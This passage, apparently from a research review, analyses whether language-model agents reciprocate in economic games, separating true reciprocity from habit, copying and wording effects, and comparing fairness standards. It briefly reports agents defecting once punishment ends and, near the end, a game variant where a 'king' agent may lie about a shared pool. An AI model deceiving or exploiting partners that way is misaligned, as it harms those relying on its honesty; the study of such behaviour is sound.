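A plain response gap would make the same agent look much more reciprocal. In a long game against tit-for-tat, the two players would make the same move in six rounds out of seven, because tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move and the agent often repeats it. The agent would therefore cooperate after 83 percent of its partner's cooperative moves and 17 percent of its defections, a gap of 0.66. More than half of that gap comes from persistence. The contrasts avoid this by giving each of the four situations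 equal weight, however often it occurs.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 | 0.277 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.573 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −0.095 | 0.749 |

Han and colleagues found that persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models, though only narrowly for Claude. Four of the five still cooperated more after the partner had cooperated. Some of that response may be copying, because Option B was the cooperative choice for both players.

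Qwen cooperated about 10 percentage points less often after its partner had cooperated. The 95 percent interval, −0.107 to −0.083, makes chance an unlikely explanation. Neither reciprocity nor copying predicts a negative value, and persistence alone predicts zero. An older Gemini model in the paper's appendix also had a negative value (−0.171).

#### How much of the persistence is habit?

The persistence figures may overstate habit, because each prompt gave the agent a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". An agent that always follows its persona makes similar moves throughout a game without looking at its last move. For example, a model that cooperates 85 percent of the time with one persona and 15 percent with the other, regardless of earlier moves, would have a persistence of 0.49 and a reciprocity of 0 across the two sets of games combined.

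This matters most for Qwen, whose cooperation rate differed by about 70 points between the personas, so much of its persistence of 0.749 could come from the persona line. It matters little for Claude and GPT, whose rates differed much less.

Oddly, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Han and colleagues do not establish why, but the models may have misread the payoffs. The prompts state payoffs as penalties, and the Chinese and Arabic versions also tell the player to maximise a reward. If a model treats the penalties as rewards, Option B always earns the player more and Option A becomes the helpful choice. A selfish player would then pick B, which the researchers count as cooperation. Asking the models what each outcome was worth to them would test this explanation.

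### Types of model, and where a copier would fall

Besides the strict reciprocators described earlier, Affonso distinguishes three types of model. Grudge-holders also cooperate often after the partner cooperated, but almost never after it defected. Unconditional defectors such as GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperate in either case (2.1 and 1.0 percent). LLaMA 3.3 70B is the only model of its type, because it cooperated less often after the partner cooperated (14.3 percent) than after it defected (22.2 percent).

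An agent that perfectly copied its partner's last move would cooperate after 100 percent of cooperative moves and 0 percent of defections, so on a literal reading it is a grudge-holder. If it made a random error in one round out of 20, the rates would be 95 and 5 percent and it would count as a strict reciprocator, much like Claude Opus 4.6. The boundary between the two categories is also loose. Affonso calls GPT-4.1 a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Pro a grudge-holder, although GPT-4.1 forgave fewer defections (1.5 percent, compared with 2.8 percent).

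The label "grudge-holder" also implies more than the two rates can show. A player who holds a grudge keeps punishing a partner who has gone back to cooperating, whereas a copier cooperates again in the next round. Telling them apart requires looking at what the model does after its partner has defected once and then cooperated. The rates don't rule out persistent punishment either, because Affonso combined rounds against many opponents, including tit-for-tat.

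The final round provides better evidence against habit. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in each of the first nine rounds, then in none in the tenth. Neither copying nor persistence would produce such a sudden change, so the model must have used the announced length of the game. But this is poor evidence of reciprocity, because the model stopped repaying cooperation as soon as its partner could no longer punish it. The model could also have been recalling standard textbook advice, which is to defect in the last round.

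Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 percent of its final rounds, when it had nothing left to gain from cooperating. This fits Fehr and Gächter's definition of reciprocity better, but a copier or a persistent cooperator would also have kept cooperating.

### Adapting to what partners do

If habit or recall fully explained the behaviour, models would not adjust to their partners. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that they mostly do not adjust. Level-k theory ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason about others. Teo claims that a model retrieves a level for the type of game it sees and keeps to it throughout.

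The evidence about partners comes from a public goods game played by Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four players each get 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6 and each of the others gains 0.4.

Teo first told each model the average contribution of the others, then asked for its own. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 more, depending on the temperature setting. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 given by people who cooperate conditionally. The larger model was therefore using information about its partners. A model that fully copied the others would give one more token for each extra token they gave, so a smaller increase could come from partial copying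 as well as from reciprocity.

Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Teo concludes that the models do not revise their beliefs during a game. This does not quite follow, because each group consisted of copies of one model. People often contribute less over time because some members of their group give little, and groups of similar players have less reason to do so. Players who partly match each other can settle at a steady level even if they are all paying attention to what the others give. Adding a scripted player that stops contributing halfway through would better test whether the models revise their beliefs.

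*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) comes closer to this test. Models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies. When an opponent changed strategy, the models detected the change within a few rounds and adjusted their play, though they adapted less well than people to changes in the surrounding conditions. Their response to opponents is fairly strong evidence against a fixed style of play, but not against copying, because a player that copies its partner's last move also changes its play one round after its partner does.

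### When sensitivity to wording counts against reciprocity

People respond to wording too. Han and colleagues cite research in which people reverse their choices when the same problem is described in a different but logically equivalent way. People also learn from others when a favour calls for a return, and a person who repays a neighbour because their parents taught them to is still reciprocating. So the fact that a model learned its behaviour from text does not by itself show that it isn't reciprocating.

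Labels can also carry information that a reciprocator should use. A partner who chooses "Defect" seems more hostile than one who chooses "Square", even when the payoffs are the same, and a player who cares about intentions may reasonably respond differently. Neutral labels could therefore weaken real reciprocity by making the partner's intentions harder to read.

The comparison with people has limits, however. Raising the stakes in human experiments usually has a modest effect, which tends to go in the same direction across studies of the same game. When Han and colleagues rescaled the penalties, Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent, and some other models' rates moved in the opposite direction. People are also sensitive to wording, but that does not make such large and inconsistent effects look like an ordinary social response.

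The names of the options can change how often a model helps without changing how much its help depends on the partner's earlier act. Suppose a model helps after 95 percent of kind acts and 55 percent of unkind ones when the options are called Cooperate and Defect, and after 60 and 20 percent when they are called Circle and Square. The words Cooperate and Defect raise the rate of help by 35 points, but the response gap is 40 points in both versions, so the words do not explain the gap. If the rates with Circle and Square were instead both 40 percent, the gap would disappear when the words were removed. That would count against reciprocity, provided that the model could still identify which option helped its partner.

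The clearest negative result would come from single rounds with separate labels for the two roles, repeated with different stories and payoffs. Suppose the gap was large in the textbook game but stayed close to zero in all these versions, even though the model correctly identified the kind option. Wording or recall would then explain the textbook result, and there would be little reason to call it reciprocity.

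## Turn-taking and joint choices, where copying the partner fails

In Battle of the Sexes, a player returns a concession by choosing the opposite of what the partner chose, so the game can show whether language models return concessions when they can't do it by copying. The models in the studies below mostly did not return them, but a lack of reciprocity is only one possible reason.

### GPT-4 and a partner that takes turns

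Akata and colleagues tested five models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. In their version of the game, if both players choose football, the one who prefers it gets 10 and the other gets 7. If both choose ballet, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. The scripted partner alternates between the two options, starting with the model's favourite.

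GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so it matched its partner's choice in only five rounds out of ten and earned 50 points. Going along with the partner would have earned 85. GPT-4 was not copying its partner, since a copier that opened with its favourite would have matched the partner only once.

The wording of the prompt does not seem to explain why GPT-4 sticks to its favourite option. Akata and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, changed the letters, gave the payoffs in points, dollars or coins, and presented the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. GPT-4 stuck to its favourite each time. When they gradually changed the payoffs until the other option became its favourite, GPT-4 switched to that one and stuck to it, so its choices did at least depend on its own payoffs.

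Selfishness does not explain the result, because in every second round going along would have earned GPT-4 7 points and insisting earned it nothing.

When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next choice during the game, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5. When they showed it the same game as an outside observer, it did so from round 3. They then had it predict the partner's choice before making its own, and it began alternating in round 5. If it kept alternating with the partner for the rest of the game, it earned 71 points.

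Predicting the partner's move before choosing also helped GPT-4 play with people. In an experiment with 195 people recruited online, those who played against the version that predicted first coordinated with their partner significantly more often, earned more, and were more likely to believe that the partner was human. The 2023 model could therefore take turns, but did not do so unprompted. However, going along with a predictable partner raises GPT-4's own payoff in the same round, so its improvement is not evidence that it was reciprocating.

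### Later models that agree without taking turns

In February 2025, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues ran Battle of the Sexes with the same payoffs on four later models (*FAIRGAME*). Two agents running on the same model played ten rounds. The researchers wrote the prompts in five languages and described each agent as either "cooperative" or "selfish".

Pairs of every model chose the same venue more often as the game went on, but their final rates differed widely. By the last rounds, pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents chose the same venue nearly every time. GPT-4o pairs (listed as GPT-4 in the paper's table of models) did so moderately often, Mistral Large pairs still chose different venues fairly often, and Llama 3.1 405B pairs remained largely uncoordinated.

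The differences may partly reflect how literally each model took its assigned personality. Pairs with selfish agents met much less often, although a selfish player gains nothing by spending the evening alone. The models seem to have understood "selfish" as an instruction to insist on their favourite, even when doing so lost them points.

Buscemi and colleagues plotted only whether the two choices matched, so even the near-perfect result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not evidence of turn-taking. A pair that goes to the football ten times matches every time, and so does a pair that alternates. Total points cannot distinguish the two pairs either, because the first earns 100 and 70 and the second earns 85 each, which is 170 in both cases.

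A simple rule can produce this kind of agreement: each player repeats its choice after a successful evening and tosses a coin after a failed one. Even if the players start at different venues, there is a 94 percent chance that they have met by round 5. From then on they go to the same place every night, and one of them never gets their favourite. Coordination can therefore rise to nearly 100 percent in a pair where nobody returns a favour.

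The agents' messages to each other could show whether they see a choice as a favour. *FAIRGAME* did not allow messages, but a follow-up, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), did. It lists the most frequent words in those messages, which in Battle of the Sexes typically included "good", "think" and "appreciate". A word count cannot show what the agent appreciated, and an agent can thank its partner for a concession without making one in return.

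### Measuring who gives way, and when

A better measure takes account of the order of the outcomes by counting handovers. A handover occurs when the players meet in two consecutive rounds, at a different venue the second time. Ten rounds allow up to nine handovers. The table shows this count, devised here for illustration, for several ways of playing.

| Pattern over ten rounds | Points (football fan, ballet fan) | Rounds together | Handovers |
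|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose football | 100, 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Five rounds of football, then five of ballet | 85, 85 | 10 | 1 |
| Both alternate in step | 85, 85 | 10 | 9 |
| One always chooses football, the other alternates | 50, 35 | 5 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin (average) | 42.5, 42.5 | 5 | 1.1 |

Players can earn equal points without taking turns from round to round, as the second row shows. The fourth row shows GPT-4's game against the scripted partner. GPT-4 met its partner as often as two players choosing at random would have, but a random pair would have made about one handover and GPT-4 made none.

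Papadopoulos and colleagues develop this idea much further, with six measures of alternation for groups of any size. Their reference point is perfect alternation, in which each of *n* players wins the prize once in every *n* rounds, always in the same order. They also calculate how well random players would score on each measure, which matters because random play can share rewards quite fairly over a long game.

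They tested the measures on Q-learning agents, simple programs that keep a running estimate of the reward each action brings, in groups of two to ten. The usual measure of fairness often exceeded 0.9 out of 1, while the alternation scores fell below the random level by as much as 92 percent in groups of ten. This result doesn't show how language models such as GPT-4 or Claude would behave, but it does show that a high fairness score for a pair of language models would be poor evidence of turn-taking.

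A high alternation score can also be misleading. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play ten-round games against copies of themselves, choosing between A and B in each round. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its choice after 94 percent of rounds and Granite 3.3 8B after 92 percent. In most cases the two players switched together, from both choosing A to both choosing B and back.

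Qwen agents switched choices after every round even when this lowered their earnings. In a game called Snowdrift, both players earned 3 when both chose A and nothing when both chose B. If they chose differently, the one who chose B earned 5 and the other earned 1. Two players could average 3 each per round by both staying with A or by taking turns choosing B. If they moved together between both choosing A and both choosing B, they averaged only 1.5. In 583 of 600 Qwen pairs, both players switched after every round, and 88 percent of those pairs switched together in this way.

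Lorè and colleagues point out that players who copy each other's last move cannot produce this pattern, because they either repeat the same choice or swap choices. The Qwen agents seem to have had a habit of switching away from their own last choice, the opposite of the persistence that Han and colleagues measured.

A pair with the same habit would appear to take turns perfectly in Battle of the Sexes, which this study did not include. If they started at the same venue, they would alternate between the football and the ballet, making all nine handovers. An observer would probably say they were returning each other's favours.

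One way to detect the habit is to put the same model in a game where nobody has any reason to switch. Lorè and colleagues included one called Harmony, in which A is always the better choice for both players, and 591 of 600 Qwen pairs still alternated throughout. The habit was also fragile. When the players could exchange a one-sentence message before each round, Qwen's rate of switching fell by 83 percentage points. (The other two models, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B, switched far less to begin with.)

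### Stepping the other way on a risk scale

In Battle of the Sexes, a player either gives way completely or not at all. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which players can give way a little at a time.

Two players look for food along a line of nine locations. Each location is worth the square of its number, so location 3 is worth 9 points and location 7 is worth 49. A predator waits at the far end, and the farther the players go, the more likely it is to attack. An attack takes away 10 points. The players have to learn the odds from experience.

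Each player completed 120 trials alone and then 60 with a partner. In the paired trials, each predicted where the partner would go and then privately chose a location. The pair went to the midpoint of the two choices, rounded up if necessary, and both players got the result. Each then rated their own share of the credit or blame.

Okada and colleagues compared 764 people from an earlier experiment with 800 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B. Without instructions, the agents' attitudes to risk varied only about half as much as people's, which would have left them with little to compromise over. The researchers therefore gave each agent a short persona that made it cautious, neutral or bold, and paired the personas in four combinations.

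#### Both groups converged

People and agents both moved towards their partners. Compared with their solo choices, the more cautious person in a pair moved forward by 0.34 locations on average, and the bolder one moved back by 0.54. Among the agents, the more cautious one moved further, by 0.67 locations compared with 0.36 for the bolder one.

Self-interest may explain the direction of the larger move. Going farther along the line usually brought high rewards, and the agents gained 2.4 points per trial from being in a pair, compared with 1.4 for people. Okada and colleagues conclude that the agents were more likely to compromise when compromising increased their rewards.

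An agent can also end up closer to its partner without responding to the partner's moves from trial to trial. Suppose a bold agent moves from 7 to 6 when it first meets a cautious partner, then stays at 6 for 60 trials. Its average would suggest a compromise, even though it ignored every later step the partner took.

#### Why repaying gives a negative number

To find out whether players responded to each other's steps, Okada and colleagues predicted each player's next step from the distance between the players, whether the predator had just attacked, and the partner's previous step. They counted steps towards the predator as positive and steps away as negative.

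Suppose a cautious player is at 3 and a bold partner is at 7. The partner gives way by moving back to 6, a step of −1, and the cautious player reciprocates by moving forward to 4, a step of +1. Because the two steps have opposite signs, reciprocity produces a negative coefficient. Copying the partner's step would instead move the cautious player back to 2, leaving the two as far apart as before and producing a positive coefficient.

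| Effect on a player's next step | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each location by which the player is ahead of the partner | −0.371 | −0.076 |
| Each location of the partner's previous step | −0.147 | −0.016 |
| An attack on the last trial | −0.357 | −0.038 |

When a partner moved by one location, people moved about 0.15 of a location the other way on average. The agents' corresponding coefficient was −0.016, which is not distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.10). There are enough data to rule out a response as strong as the human one, because the 95 percent interval runs only from about −0.04 to 0, and −0.04 is about a quarter of the human response.

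The agents also did less to close a gap. According to the estimates, being four locations ahead of the partner would pull a person back by about 1.5 locations on the next trial, and an agent by 0.3.

An agent that sometimes copied its partner's steps and sometimes repaid them could seem unresponsive, with a coefficient near zero, because the two tendencies would cancel out, as with crossed labels in the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers could check this by numbering the line from opposite ends for the two players. An agent that copied the change in its partner's number would then move the same way as one that reciprocated, so the two tendencies would add up.

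#### Other reasons for moving the opposite way

The human coefficient may not reflect reciprocity alone. Because the pair goes to the midpoint of the two choices, a player who wants a particular joint location also has a selfish reason to move in the opposite direction from the partner. If a player wants the pair to go to 5 and the partner chooses 7, the player chooses 3. When the partner drops back to 6, the player moves up to 4. This looks like returning a concession, but the player is only keeping the midpoint at 5.

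Okada and colleagues estimated how much weight each player gave to the partner's preferred location. About 18 percent of people had a negative weight, which indicates this kind of counteracting. If those people had cancelled every step completely and nobody else had responded, the average coefficient would have been about −0.18, more than enough to produce the human result. However, 25 percent of the agents had a negative weight, so by the same reasoning their coefficient should have been about −0.25. It was close to zero, so counteracting is probably not the main explanation.

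The predator is a more serious problem. Suppose it attacks and hits both players on trial 10. Both step back on trial 11, then regain the confidence to step forward on trial 12. The analysis compares one player's forward step on trial 12 with the partner's backward step on trial 11, so it counts them as moving in opposite directions, even though neither player was responding to the other.

The published equation adjusts for an attack on trial 11 but not for one on trial 10, and it leaves out the player's own step on trial 11. People reacted to attacks about nine times as strongly as agents did, so some of the difference between −0.147 and −0.016 could reflect people's reactions to attacks rather than reciprocity. A scripted partner whose steps were unrelated to the attacks would remove this doubt.

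#### Credit, blame and the limits of the experiment

The agents' ratings of credit and blame show that they did register some information about their partners. They claimed more responsibility when they had chosen a riskier location than their partner had, and this effect was about as large as it was in people (0.049 per location compared with 0.042). But they divided responsibility equally in 74 percent of trials and never claimed all of it.

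People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences tended to claim less credit for successes relative to the blame they accepted for failures (*r* = −0.25). The relationship was weaker among the agents and disappeared after Okada and colleagues adjusted for the distance between partners. An agent's judgement of who was responsible is therefore a weak predictor of whether it will give way.

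The study covers a single model, and the agents played only with each other. The personas may also have made the agents less likely to change their choices in response to a partner, because an agent that has just read "you lean toward the bolder option" has been told how to choose. The agents answered with a single digit and wrote no reasoning first, so they had less opportunity than a reasoning model to work out what a partner's step meant.

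### Three explanations for a failure to give back

An agent that does not give back may have no tendency to repay favours. It may instead be unable to plan, since taking turns can mean accepting a lower payoff now for higher ones later. Or it may not recognise the partner's choice as a concession, and so have no reason to return it.

GPT-4's failure against the scripted partner is weak evidence for any of these. Going along with the partner required neither generosity nor a plan, because it earned 7 points immediately. GPT-4 predicted the partner's moves correctly, so it had detected the pattern, but a player can predict that the partner will choose F next without understanding who gives something up by choosing F. GPT-4 did better when it predicted the partner's move before choosing its own, which suggests a simpler fault, that it did not use the pattern it had detected when choosing its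 move.

Akata and colleagues favour an explanation based on planning. They report that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or when they varied the chance that the game would continue, whereas people often do. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 planned poorly, but it may not apply to later models such as Gemini 3 Pro, which stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's games.

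Akata and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiment suggests that a model's interpretation of a move also matters. When a scripted partner defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. When the prompt mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again. The partner's moves were the same, but GPT-4 now had a reason to see the defection as an accident. Adding a sentence to the Battle of the Sexes prompt saying that the partner had just given up its favourite option would test whether the model fails there because it doesn't recognise the concession.

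Poor planning is a less likely explanation in Okada and colleagues' task, because a small step towards the partner affects the result on the same trial. The agents also knew their partners' positions. A lack of reciprocity therefore fits their behaviour better than it fits GPT-4's. However, the agents rated positions, so their ratings do not show whether they saw a particular step as a concession.

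A single decision could distinguish the three explanations more clearly. The researcher shows the model one earlier round, in which the partner gave up its favourite and the model got 10 points. The model then decides alone where both players will go in a final round. It can take 10 and leave the partner with 7, or take 7 and give the partner 10. The model doesn't have to coordinate with the partner or plan for later rounds, and it gets 3 fewer points if it reciprocates. In a separate conversation, the researcher asks the model which player gave something up in the earlier round.

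| Explanation | Who gave something up? | Choice for the final round |
|---|---|---|
| No tendency to repay | Answers correctly | Own favourite |
| Tendency to repay, but poor planning | Answers correctly | Partner's favourite |
| Concession not recognised | Answers incorrectly | Own favourite |

A model that chooses the partner's favourite venue might be generous, or might be alternating out of habit like Qwen 2.5 7B. A control like the one for the trust game, with the earlier venue picked by a random draw, would rule out both explanations. Only a model that repays concessions would then choose its own favourite, because the partner conceded nothing.

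## What counts as a fair return when payoffs are unequal

An agent can repay every favour by its own standard and still look ungrateful to an experimenter who applies another standard. If helping has the same cost and the same benefit whichever player does it, one helpful act repays another on any reasonable measure. When the costs and benefits differ, players can try to equalise the number of helpful acts, the benefits, the costs or the final payoffs, and each choice leads to a different return.

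### One exchange, four standards

Suppose X and Y can help each other as often as they like. Each time X helps, X loses 1 point and Y gains 6. Each time Y helps, Y loses 2 points and X gains 4. Let *x* be the number of times X helps and *y* the number of times Y helps.

- **Equal acts.** The players are even when *x* = *y*, so X helps once for each time Y helps.
- **Equal benefits.** Y has gained 6*x* and X has gained 4*y*. Setting 6*x* = 4*y* gives *x*/*y* = 2/3.
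- **Equal costs.** X has paid *x* and Y has paid 2*y*. Setting *x* = 2*y* gives *x*/*y* = 2.
- **Equal final payoffs.** X ends with 4*y* − *x* and Y with 6*x* − 2*y*. Setting these equal gives 7*x* = 6*y*, so *x*/*y* = 6/7.

The table shows what happens under each standard if Y helps 21 times.

| Standard | X's acts per act of Y | Times X helps | X's final points | Y's final points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
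| Equal acts | 1 | 21 | 63 | 84 |
| Equal benefits | 2/3 | 14 | 70 | 42 |
| Equal costs | 2 | 42 | 42 | 210 |
| Equal final payoffs | 6/7 | 18 | 66 | 66 |

Costs show how much a partner was willing to give up, and benefits show how much the recipient has to be grateful for. Acts are the easiest to count. Equal final payoffs correspond to the equal split in the trust game, but an agent that dislikes inequality would aim for them even without wanting to repay anyone.

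Suppose X tries to match benefits and so helps 14 times. An experimenter who expects equal acts would conclude that X left a third of Y's favours unreturned, while one who expects equal costs would conclude that X returned only a third of what it owed.

Under all four standards, X helps more if Y has helped more, and doesn't help at all if Y never does. If X helps after two thirds of Y's helpful acts and never otherwise, its response gap is 0.67 instead of 1. None of the standards produces a gap of 0, so they can explain why X returns little help, but not why X would help equally often whether or not Y had helped.

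An experimenter can work out which standard an agent uses by changing one cost or benefit at a time and measuring how many times X helps for each time Y helps. Doubling the cost of Y's help from 2 to 4 raises this ratio from 2 to 4 under equal costs and from 6/7 to 8/7 under equal payoffs, but doesn't change it under the other two standards. Doubling the benefit of X's help from 6 to 12 instead lowers the ratio from 2/3 to 1/3 under equal benefits and from 6/7 to 6/13 under equal payoffs, but doesn't change it under equal costs or for an agent that counts acts.

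### Two reciprocators who punish each other

X does best under the equal-benefits standard, which requires the fewest acts from X, and Y does best under the equal-costs standard. Suppose each sincerely believes in the standard that suits it, and they take turns repaying what they last received.

Y starts by helping 18 times. X repays the benefit it received by helping 12 times, which costs X 12 points. Y repays that cost by helping 6 times. X then helps 4 times, and Y helps twice. Help has fallen from 18 acts to 2, although both players have repaid everything they thought they owed. X looked like a cheat to Y from the start, because Y thought X owed 36 acts for the first 18.

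If they swapped standards, X would help twice each time Y helped, and Y would help three times for every two times X helped. The number of helpful acts would triple with each full exchange.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) examines this kind of failure, in which reciprocating agents punish each other because they hold different standards. Low cooperation between two agents is therefore weak evidence that either of them lacks reciprocity. Running both players on the same model doesn't remove the problem, because a model may favour whichever standard suits the role it is playing. A scripted partner is a better test, since the experimenter can vary its generosity and see whether the agent helps more or less in response.

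### What tit-for-tat equalises

*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) works out what a player can guarantee through its own strategy, whatever the partner does. In the symmetric donation game, each player can give up some of its own payoff to raise the other's by more, and the amounts are the same for both. Tit-for-tat guarantees equal average payoffs in this game, but only if the game never ends.

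Tit-for-tat guarantees equal average payoffs only in an endless game, because it copies the partner's previous move and so responds one round late. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 2, and the partner never helps. The tit-for-tat player loses 1 point in the first round, the partner gains 2, and neither helps after that. Over an endless game, this 3-point difference averages to zero per round. In a game that lasts five rounds on average, it comes to 0.6 points per round.

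When costs and benefits differ between players, Dimou and McAvoy distinguish equality from fairness. Equality means both players get the same payoff. Fairness, as they define it, means the payoffs keep the same ratio as when both players help. In the example with X and Y, if each player helps once, X ends up with 4 − 1 = 3 points and Y with 6 − 2 = 4, so a fair division gives X three points for every four of Y's.

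Tit-for-tat makes the two players help equally often in an endless game, so it produces this fair division. The 63 and 84 points in the table are in a 3-to-4 ratio. A tit-for-tat player in role X is therefore fair in Dimou and McAvoy's sense but earns fewer points than Y.

X can guarantee equality instead by returning slightly fewer favours. It never helps first or after Y has refused. After Y has helped, X helps with probability 6/(7λ), where λ is the chance that the game continues another round. Dividing by λ compensates for games that end before X can respond. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this works only if λ is at least 6/7, so the game must last at least seven rounds on average.

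Y can't guarantee equality in the same way, because it would have to help seven times for every six times X helps. If X helped in every round, Y would have no rounds left for the extra help.

In a very long game, an X that plays for equal payoffs has a response gap of about 0.86, while a tit-for-tat copier has a gap of 1. An experimenter who ranked agents by response gap would therefore place the copier above the agent playing for equal payoffs. These results are about strategies, so they don't show which of these aims, if any, a language model has.

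### Judging each agent by what it could have earned

Researchers who train agents to be fair also have to choose a standard. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) work with reinforcement learners rather than language models. They call a social dilemma asymmetric if the players' rewards differ when both cooperate, when both defect, when a player defects on a cooperator, or when a player cooperates with a defector. A difference in any of these cases is enough. The example with X and Y is asymmetric because the rewards differ in every case except when neither helps.

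Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence.

| Choices | First prisoner's sentence | Second prisoner's sentence (previous conviction) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 year | 6 years |
| Only the first defects | 0 years | 8 years |
| Only the second defects | 3 years | 5 years |
| Both defect | 2 years | 7 years |

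One training method reduces an agent's reward when it earns less than the others, and also when it earns more. If both prisoners cooperate, the second serves five years longer than the first. If only the second defects, its sentence falls by a year and the difference shrinks to two years. A penalty meant to encourage fairness therefore gives the second prisoner an extra reason to betray a cooperating partner.

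The correction is to place each reward within the agent's own range before comparing it with anyone else's:

corrected reward = (reward − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward).

The second prisoner's sentences range from eight years to five, so a six-year sentence scores (−6 + 8) / 3 = 0.67. The first prisoner's one-year sentence also scores (−1 + 3) / 3 = 0.67, so mutual cooperation now counts as equal treatment. If the second prisoner defects on a cooperator, it scores 1 and its partner scores 0, and the penalty for being ahead discourages this.

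Demir and colleagues also hold agents with more influence on the environment to a higher standard, and let agents learn from local feedback instead of seeing everyone's rewards. They report that cooperation emerged faster than with existing methods when the agents' situations differed.

The correction works well for a fixed disadvantage like the previous conviction, but it is not neutral, because it can change which player seems worse off in the same exchange. When X and Y both help, X earns 3 and Y earns 4, so X seems worse off. X's possible rewards run from −1 to 4 and Y's from −2 to 6, which gives corrected scores of 0.80 for X and 0.75 for Y, so after the correction Y seems slightly worse off.

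In the training method, the range also comes from the lowest and highest smoothed rewards the agent has had so far. An agent that has always done badly could therefore score close to 1 as soon as it does slightly better. Anyone who used this correction to judge whether a return was fair would need to calculate the range from the rules of the game.

### When one agent values the goods more

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that language models switched abruptly from cooperative to selfish play as the difference between their valuations grew. In one of the games, two agents running on Gemini Pro each choose a quantity of a good. Each agent values every unit at a fixed amount, and the price per unit equals the total quantity they choose. An agent that takes less therefore makes the good cheaper for its partner.

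When a unit was worth 15 to both agents, they opened with the selfish choice of 5 units each and earned 25 each. One agent cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had settled on 3.75, which earned them 28.1 each.

The researchers also controlled the partner to see how an agent would respond. When the partner raised its quantity to 5.625, the agent raised its own to 5. When the partner then dropped to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75. This is some evidence of reciprocity, but an agent that partly copied its partner's number would also move up and down with it. In the final round, an agent made the choice that was best for itself alone, which suggests it had held back earlier for later gains. One prompt Yao and colleagues used for a related game even told the agent to match low bids and punish exploitation.

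Yao and colleagues then made the good worth more to one agent than to the other. When the difference in value was small, the agents still behaved alike, and the one that valued the good less held back from its selfish choice. When the difference was large, both played more or less selfishly. They describe the change as sudden but do not report the difference in value at which it happened.

Self-interest could explain such a switch. Suppose a unit is worth 15 to agent 1 and 9 to agent 2.

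| How they play | Quantities | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 7 and 1 | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Best equal quantities for the pair | 3 and 3 | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Highest possible total | 7.5 and 0 | 56.25 | 0 | 56.25 |

Agent 1 would lose 22 points by agreeing to equal quantities, and the pair would earn less in total than if both were selfish. Agent 1 can earn at most 28.1 when quantities are equal, and it earns more than that under selfish play once agent 2's value is about 6 percent below its own. Beyond that point, agent 2's restraint doesn't help agent 1 enough to make matching worthwhile, however willing agent 1 is to return favours that benefit it.

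The highest total payoff is no better as a standard, because reaching it requires agent 2 to take nothing for agent 1's benefit. Agent 1 could compensate agent 2 only if the agents can make payments to each other.

The agents also did not know each other's valuations. Yao and colleagues found from the agents' written reasoning that they tended to assume the other agent's valuation matched their own. An agent that assumes this will misjudge how much its partner gave up by holding back. It may see a small quantity as a generous concession when the partner didn't want much.

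The switch therefore shows that joint play breaks down when interests differ, but it doesn't measure reciprocity. To measure reciprocity, the researchers would need to raise and lower the partner's quantity again at each difference in value. If the agent still took less after the partner did, allowing for its own best response, it could be reciprocating even though the two quantities were far apart.

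### A king who takes what the others leave

Unequal power raises a similar problem. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) adapted an experiment with human groups into a game for four agents, who share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In the basic version, each agent can take up to $30 per round. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains.

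Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Taking another $3 raises an agent's own payoff for the round by 0.25 and lowers each of the others' by 0.75, so an agent that takes less helps the others at a small cost to itself.

In the king version, three peasants choose first and the king then sees what they took. The king has no $30 limit and can take everything that is left. In the boss version, the boss also moves last but still has the $30 limit. In another version, the king can lie about the size of the pool.

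Borah measured payoff equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a score of 1 means all four agents earned the same. Scores were close to 1 when the four agents were equals. Across eleven models, equality fell by an average of 4.3 percent with a boss, 14.6 percent with a king and 28.6 percent with a king who could lie.

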